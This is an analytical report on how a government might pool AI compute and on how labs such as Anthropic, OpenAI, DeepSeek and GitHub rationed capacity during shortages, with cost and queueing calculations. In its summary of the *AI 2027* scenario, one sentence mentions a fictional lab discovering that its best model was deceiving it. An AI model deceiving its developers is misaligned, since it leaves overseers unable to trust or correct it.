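In the formula, 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the bracket adds up three years of spending, with chips becoming 30 per cent better value each year. The next three terms are the yearly budget in dollars, the calculations per second that one dollar buys, and the number of seconds in a 100-day run. The 0.4 accounts for chips reaching 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, and the 2 accounts for a number format that doubles that speed. At the Manhattan Project's level of spending, the result would be half as large.

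Berg and Ho's second estimate started from Nvidia's sales. If the project gathered most of the AI hardware in the United States, it would have about 27 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between their two estimates and is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They thought a national project could reach that scale roughly two years early.

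Electricity was the obvious obstacle. Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City's average use, and very large power plants have usually taken about five years to build. But developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho proposed concentrating most of it at the project's site and using the Defense Production Act to give the project's equipment orders priority. As an alternative, they suggested requisitioning power from plants near the big data-centre sites at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, which would take about 2 per cent of generating capacity in Texas or 6 per cent in Pennsylvania. This alternative has a legal flaw, because Congress let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953.

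Berg and Ho raise serious objections themselves. A war over Taiwan might lead a government to start such a project, but it would also cut off the chips the project needed. Labs also have to run experiments at intermediate sizes before a very large training run, and more money can only partly shorten that work. A buyer on this scale would also push up prices.

The $730 billion that four companies plan to spend in 2026 is three times the Apollo-level budget of $244 billion a year. Not all of the companies' spending is on AI or American sites, but a government project with the Apollo-level budget would no longer outspend the industry. Its advantage would have to come from pooling the companies' compute. Berg and Ho thought that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest a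 somewhat smaller gain. They put the five largest US labs' combined compute at about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times OpenAI's.

Berg and Ho assume ample investment and political support, and they say they are not predicting a national project. Their calculation is good evidence that the supply of chips and power would not rule one out. They do not estimate how likely it is that a president would propose it, that Congress would pay for it, or that companies would give up their machines.

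### Pooling rivals' compute in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how the politics might work in a scenario about a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, whose US competitors are a few months behind and whose main foreign rival is the Chinese lab DeepCent. In August 2027 the White House draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain.

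The government carries out a version of the plan in one of the scenario's two endings. OpenBrain has found that its best model is deceiving it and has replaced that model with a safer but weaker one, and DeepCent is catching up. In November 2027 the president uses the Act to shut down the most advanced projects of five other US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while DeepCent has about 10 per cent. Pooling the compute is meant to widen OpenBrain's lead, giving it time to work on safety without losing the race.

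The transfer in *AI 2027* is partial and mostly voluntary. US companies hold 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in the scenario, but 20 per cent of the world total stays outside the pool because it is in small clusters, does critical work or is too hard to secure. OpenBrain therefore gets only three fifths of the American compute it didn't already have. The companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and many of their staff join OpenBrain.

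The need for consent is the weakest part of the scenario. If each of five companies had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, all five would agree only about a third of the time:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Companies would watch one another's decisions, so a credible threat could lead them all to comply. But a single refusal could lead to a long court case over the price. Shareholders might also object to a token payment for assets worth tens of billions of dollars.

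It is also unclear whether the researchers would come. S.K., a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, expects OpenBrain to absorb researchers from the other projects. Hallard's account suggests that some would rather resign, especially those who had left one lab over how it handled safety. OpenBrain might then have its competitors' chips without the people who knew how best to use them.

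Choosing which lab should receive the compute would also be harder in reality. Hallard describes the top places on the leaderboards changing within weeks, so there may be no clear leader. Epoch AI found in 2026 that frontier labs did not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so to give one lab half of it, a president would have to displace many cloud customers who don't build frontier models.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write the scenario. They call it their best guess at one of many possible futures. The pooling happens after 2026, when they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They say the scenario is not a recommendation. According to Axios' *First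 look* (2026), one of them, Thomas Larsen, was promoting a plan in July 2026 for a slower and less concentrated path, in which "multiple companies across multiple countries" would develop AI under an international agreement.

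## How AI companies change products when compute is short

No government is known to have taken chips from a frontier lab, so nobody has seen what a lab would cut. The closest evidence comes from ordinary shortages in 2025 and 2026, when demand repeatedly outgrew capacity and companies had to decide which customers would get less.

### Limits on heavy use and busy hours

Anthropic first restricted its heaviest users. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits on its paid Pro and Max plans, which it expected to affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers. In its notice, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said that some people ran Claude Code, its programming tool, in the background day and night. One had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan.

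In March 2026 Anthropic made its usage limits depend on the time of day. Between 5 am and 11 am Pacific time on weekdays, when working hours in Europe and America overlap, users ran out of their allowance for each five-hour session sooner. The weekly allowance stayed the same, so anyone who could wait until the evening lost little. According to an employee's post reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), about 7 per cent of users would reach a limit they would not have reached before, but only about 2 per cent of those on the most expensive plan would.

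These peak-hour limits lasted about six weeks. On 6 May Anthropic lifted them for paying users of Claude Code, doubled the tool's five-hour limits and let developers send more requests to its Opus models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes these changes to the Colossus 1 deal and other recent agreements. The Colossus chips were still due to arrive "within the month", so the prospect of new capacity may have been enough for Anthropic to relax its limits. The announcement does not mention free users, whom the March change had also covered.

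DeepSeek responded to a shortage of compute by restricting free users. In November 2026 some of them reached a new daily limit in less than two hours, which DeepSeek attributed to busy servers in a notice. It also reduced the longest text they could enter to about 40,000 characters and stopped letting them continue older conversations. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* quotes an industry insider who described a trade-off between training, free chat and the paid service for developers. The company had no paid plan for its app, so users who offered to pay for more could not. In the week before the Yicai report, one of DeepSeek's models handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, more than any other model there.

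### Turning away new customers

On 20 April 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, stopped accepting new subscribers to most individual plans for its AI assistant, Copilot. It also tightened usage limits and changed which models were available. GitHub said it did this to "protect the experience for existing customers", who had begun running AI agents for hours on several tasks at once. A handful of such requests could cost more than a month's subscription, an executive acknowledged in a post quoted in The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups*. GitHub therefore had a pricing problem as well as a capacity problem. It kept the free plan open and began to readmit paying subscribers in stages about eight weeks later, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

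The Chinese lab Moonshot also suspended new subscriptions in July, when demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded its computing capacity (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

In September, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a handful of business customers while it added capacity. It then opened the model to paying users, and within days demand was so high that it stopped selling its $200 Pro plan. Existing subscribers kept their service, and the cheaper plans stayed on sale. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of product, called the pause "the smallest step" that would keep access as broad as possible (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*).

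OpenAI turned away the customers willing to pay most, but those customers could pay less for each unit of computing. The Pro plan gave 20 times the usage of the Plus plan, which cost $20 when OpenAI paused Plus sign-ups during a similar rush in 2023. At that price, a Pro subscriber who used the whole allowance paid half as much per unit as a Plus subscriber who did the same. Horizon made a similar choice when it kept its last vials of Tepezza for patients already in treatment.

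When the $200 plan returned, new subscribers got a smaller allowance at the same price. OpenAI said the change reflected its "increasingly efficient models" and let existing subscribers keep the old allowance until 29 October. By late November, it had cancelled the reduction and added a $500 plan with much faster answers from its best models, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The new plan let customers who had been unable to buy more service in September pay extra for faster answers.

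### The best model costs extra

Anthropic limited subscribers' access to Fable 5 when it launched the model on 9 June 2026. Their plans included it for two weeks, after which they would have to buy credits at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* quoted Anthropic as saying that it would restore the model to subscriptions "when sufficient capacity allows". Anthropic announced the limit three days before the export-control order, so the order did not cause it.

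After the order ended, Anthropic reversed its decision for its higher-paying customers. From 20 July, subscribers to Max and the premium Team plan could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Those on cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit and then had to pay for each use. A temporary bonus ended at the same time, which cut everyone's regular limits by a third, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. The same split between plans still applies to the latest version, Fable 5.2, and free users get no Fable model (Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*).

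The Decoder and Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attribute the partial reversal to competition. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed about as well at a third of the cost, and few people would pay $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to serve Fable to so many subscribers, but the company has not said.

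### What OpenAI gave up with Sora

The largest known cut was OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video generator. Sora was so popular in late 2025 that OpenAI limited free users to six videos a day. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* quotes Sora's head, Bill Peebles, who wrote that "our GPUs are melting", and notes that Google had similar limits on its image generator at the time. OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI also dropped video generation from ChatGPT.

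OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of people and computers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we need to concentrate our compute" on automated researchers and companies, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted the capacity for coding and business products, according to Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*.

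Compute was probably a real reason for closing Sora, but the app was also easy to give up because downloads had fallen 45 per cent by January and it was expensive to run. The closure also ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though no money had changed hands, according to a source in Axios's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

OpenAI kept Sora's research team, which moved to simulating the physical world for robotics. The Sora app was due to close on 26 April and the service for paying developers on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

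### Google refuses Meta extra capacity

Business customers can also run short of compute. In March 2026 Google told Meta that it could not supply all the capacity Meta wanted for Gemini, Google's AI model, which delayed some of Meta's AI projects. Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed sources. Google and Meta declined to comment, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had acknowledged that compute shortages were holding back the growth of its cloud business, according to Quartz (2026).

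Meta used Gemini to remove harmful posts, detect scams and run customer service, but Google refused to give it more capacity. Nobody reported that Google took away capacity Meta already had. In response, Meta told staff to use tokens more carefully and moved more of the work to its own new model, Muse Spark (The Next Web, 2026). Few of Google's customers have their own model to fall back on. Some other customers also ran short, though less severely, and Meta seems to have stood out because it wanted so much (TechSpot, *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI*).

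Google also agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, $920 million a month to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips, which Google called "bridge capacity".

### Limits that had other causes

Users often blame a compute shortage when a product gets worse, sometimes wrongly. In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless, and many suspected Anthropic of secretly saving compute. The company traced the decline to three changes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). It had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort to speed up answers, introduced a bug that made the model lose track of its earlier reasoning, and told the model to write very little between steps. The changes did not apply to developers who used Claude through its programming interface.

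Anthropic denies that it deliberately degrades its models. But the lower reasoning effort would have saved compute whatever its purpose, and the company admitted in the same week that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. It also said that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". Less than a week later, a spokesperson told Axios that compute was not limiting wider access to Mythos. Both statements could be true, because Mythos had so few users.

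Two changes in December are just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT subscribers found they ran through their allowance up to 40 per cent faster after Sottiaux called the earlier way of counting a "billing mistake" (TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*). Some of Google's highest-paying users reported a 40 per cent drop in their quotas in the same week. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* attributes the drop to both a new cap and safety checks that run in the background and count towards the quota.

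### Fifty thousand chips out of a million

The effect of losing chips depends heavily on which work loses them. In an invented example, a lab has 1,000,000 chips. It uses 500,000 for inference, 350,000 for experiments and 150,000 for one main training run. A government takes 50,000, or 5 per cent of the total. The last column of the table assumes that work slows in proportion to the chips lost.

| All 50,000 chips come from | Share lost | Effect |
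|---|---|---|
| Inference | 10% | Slower answers or tighter limits the same day |
| Experiments | 14% | Six months of research take seven |
| Main training run | 33% | A 100-day run takes 150 days |

The lab would be unwise to take the chips from the training run. A 50-day delay gives competitors time to catch up, and the chips in a large run depend on one another, so engineers may have to stop and reorganise the run before continuing with fewer. Experiments are easier to cut because researchers can run fewer of them. A 10 per cent cut to inference can do more damage than it seems, although inference looks like the safest choice because it loses the smallest share.

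### Why a 10 per cent cut can triple the wait

In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random at a single server, which deals with them one at a time and takes a random time over each. If $\lambda$ requests arrive each second and the server can finish $\mu$, the average time from sending a request to getting the answer is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

The wait depends on the gap between capacity and demand. Set the server's capacity at 100 requests a second and demand at 85, so that it runs at 85 per cent load. The gap is 15. If the server loses 10 per cent of its capacity, it can finish only 90 requests and the gap shrinks to 5. The average time triples:

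$$\frac{100 - 85}{90 - 85} = 3$$

| Capacity lost | Load | Average time, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 1 |
| 2% | 87% | 1.15 times |
| 5% | 89% | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 94% | 3 times |
| 14% | 99% | 15 times |

At 15 per cent, requests arrive as fast as the server can finish them, and the queue keeps growing.

A real lab has thousands of servers, which greatly reduces waiting. When many servers share one queue, a request waits only if all of them are busy, and random fluctuations in demand tend to cancel out. With 100 servers, each handling one request at a time, at the same 85 per cent load, about 7 per cent of requests have to wait. If the lab loses ten of the servers, that share rises to about 49 per cent, but the waits are so short that the average time to an answer rises by only about 9 per cent. With 1,000 servers, the same cut would be almost impossible to notice.

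Even in a large cluster, the queue grows once demand exceeds what the remaining servers can handle. Demand varies through the day, so a cluster with an average load of 70 per cent may be nearly full on a weekday morning. Users of a large service would therefore notice little change from a small cut in compute for most of the day, but service would deteriorate suddenly at the busiest hours.

A lab can prevent this by reducing the work. In the example, a lab that has lost 10 per cent of its capacity can bring the load back to 85 per cent by serving 10 per cent fewer requests. Limiting the heaviest users causes the fewest complaints, because a small group often accounts for much of the load. The lab can also send some requests to a smaller model. If that model needs a fifth of the computing, sending it one request in eight saves 10 per cent. Lowering reasoning effort saves computing too, because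 the model writes fewer tokens before it answers, but users may notice, as Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows.

### What a lab would probably cut first

The shortages of 2025 and 2026 suggest a rough order:

1. Work that can wait, such as low-priority experiments and jobs that can run overnight. Nobody outside the lab would know.
2. Free use, especially of video and images. DeepSeek and OpenAI both made cuts here.
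3. Heavy use on flat-rate plans, above all at busy hours.
4. New customers for the most demanding plans.
5. The quality of service for existing subscribers, through smaller models or less reasoning.
6. Business customers with guaranteed capacity, and the main training run.

The evidence for the middle of this list is good because companies announced those cuts themselves. The two ends are more of a guess. Labs don't publish their research schedules, so their notices would show only product cuts even if experiments had lost far more compute. No lab in these cases said it had slowed a training run, but labs would have little reason to disclose that.

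In the invented example, the lab might take 30,000 chips from experiments (9 per cent of their chips) and 20,000 from inference (4 per cent), and the training run would finish on time. The lab could probably make up for the loss in inference by tightening limits for free users and a few thousand heavy subscribers. Most paying customers would not notice any change for months.

Competition could change the order of these cuts. Anthropic wanted to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions but couldn't, because OpenAI had a cheaper alternative. If a government took chips from only one lab, that lab would cut research more deeply to protect its users' access. If every lab lost the same share of its chips, customers would have no better alternative, and the labs could tighten usage limits with less risk of losing them.

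### Payment, notice and busy hours

The lab's choices also depend on the terms of the request.

If the government pays the market price, the lab can drop whatever earns less than the government pays. That would usually be free use. The sums are large. Google's payment to SpaceX works out at about $8,400 per chip per month, so 50,000 similar chips would cost a government

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{\$920\text{ million}}{110{,}000} \approx \$418\text{ million a month}$$

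or about $5 billion a year. With that money the lab could rent chips elsewhere, as Google did, and pass the shortage on to some other company's customers. This only works if the payment reaches the lab, and under a rated order to a cloud provider it would not.

Advance notice may help a lab more than money. OpenAI's available compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, or about threefold a year on average, according to company figures that Osmonbekov reports. A lab growing at that pace adds about 31 per cent in 90 days. The lab with a million chips would expect about 310,000 more in that time and could set aside 50,000 of them for the government without taking any from its existing products and research, though it would grow more slowly than planned. Google aims to grow even faster. Its infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to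 double its capacity to serve AI every six months, according to Fortune (2025). At that pace, losing 10 per cent of its inference capacity would set a company back about four weeks. However, new capacity arrives in large steps, so 90 days could pass without any.

Priority at busy times would require much less computing, but at the times when users need it most. Suppose the government wants the 50,000 chips only during the 30 hours a week when Anthropic tightened its limits in March 2026. If the lab takes them from inference, its users lose 10 per cent of capacity during those hours. If it pauses experiments instead, research loses under 3 per cent of its weekly chip-hours. Pausing experiments requires chips that can handle both inference and research, and experiments that can stop and restart without losing progress. A lab without these would have to bring back peak-hour limits, and its customers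 could not tell these limits from the ones in March.

### Contracts that let the owner take chips back

Labs already rent capacity they could lose at short notice. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment because "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

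Colossus 1 alone equals almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's supplier could therefore take away a far larger share than the government takes in the example, for purely commercial reasons. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, SpaceX and Meta both deliberately rent out spare capacity at attractive prices while keeping the option to reclaim it for their own researchers.

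If government claims on compute became common, labs and cloud providers would probably write similar terms for them. A contract could state how much notice customers get, which customers lose capacity first and whether they are compensated. Providers could charge less for capacity that a government may interrupt and more for capacity protected from interruption, as far as the law lets them promise that protection. Without clear terms, a single order could start a chain of disputes. Data-centre disputes already often concern guaranteed uptime and the credits providers owe downstream customers, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

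A lab could also keep spare chips for the government, but 50,000 idle chips would cost it $5 billion a year at Google's price. It would be much cheaper to use the chips that run experiments as the reserve, because they would do useful research until somebody needed them. However, each interruption would then set back future products.

A separate government cluster would spare the lab these interruptions, so customers could plan on the capacity they had booked. This makes more sense than repeated interruptions when the need is permanent, such as an intelligence agency's daily work, but it would be wasteful for a rare emergency.

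### More investment or less

Government demand for compute could lead investors to invest more or less. The main reason to expect less investment is the fear of losing control. After the June order shut off Fable 5, the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned of a "chilling effect" on research and said OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, also raised the possibility that foreign customers would move to suppliers in their own countries. A power to take compute could worry investors in the same way, since it would make returns on new data centres less certain.

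These predictions were made within days of the order. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 within weeks and GPT-6 Astra in September, so any effect on releases was small. Foreign customers also had few good alternatives outside China.

A long government contract could, however, pay for expansion. Banks lend more readily against guaranteed income, and a lab could use the contract to order chips and power that would otherwise be too risky to buy. SemiAnalysis calls it "very scary and expensive" to pay for several gigawatts in advance, especially for a company without a fast-growing and profitable business selling to developers. A government customer would help such a company most. It would do less for Anthropic or Google, which already had more demand than they could serve. They were short of chips and electricity, and more money would mainly have helped them get those sooner.

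The income also has to be dependable. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since their dispute earlier in the year. A lender would want the government to commit for several years and pay a penalty if it left early.

Even a generous contract cannot immediately replace chips that are already in use. Suppose the government takes 50,000 chips today and keeps them, and in return pays for 75,000 new ones that start work in 18 months. Until then the lab is short of 50,000 chips, which adds up to 75,000 chip-years of lost computing. Afterwards it has 25,000 more chips than it would have had, and needs another three years to make up the loss:

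$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 1.5}{75{,}000 - 50{,}000} = 3 \text{ years}$$

The lab breaks even four and a half years after the deal, and AI chips can lose most of their value sooner than that.

If the government waits for the new chips and takes its 50,000 from those, the lab loses no chips and gains 25,000 after 18 months. Google's deal with SpaceX seems to work this way. Google starts paying the full rate only in October, and it can cancel or take fewer chips at a lower fee if SpaceX misses the September delivery date. The commentator capefearadvisors infers from these terms in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that SpaceX still had to build the capacity when the two companies signed. An agency that can wait could sign the same kind of contract without taking chips from existing services.
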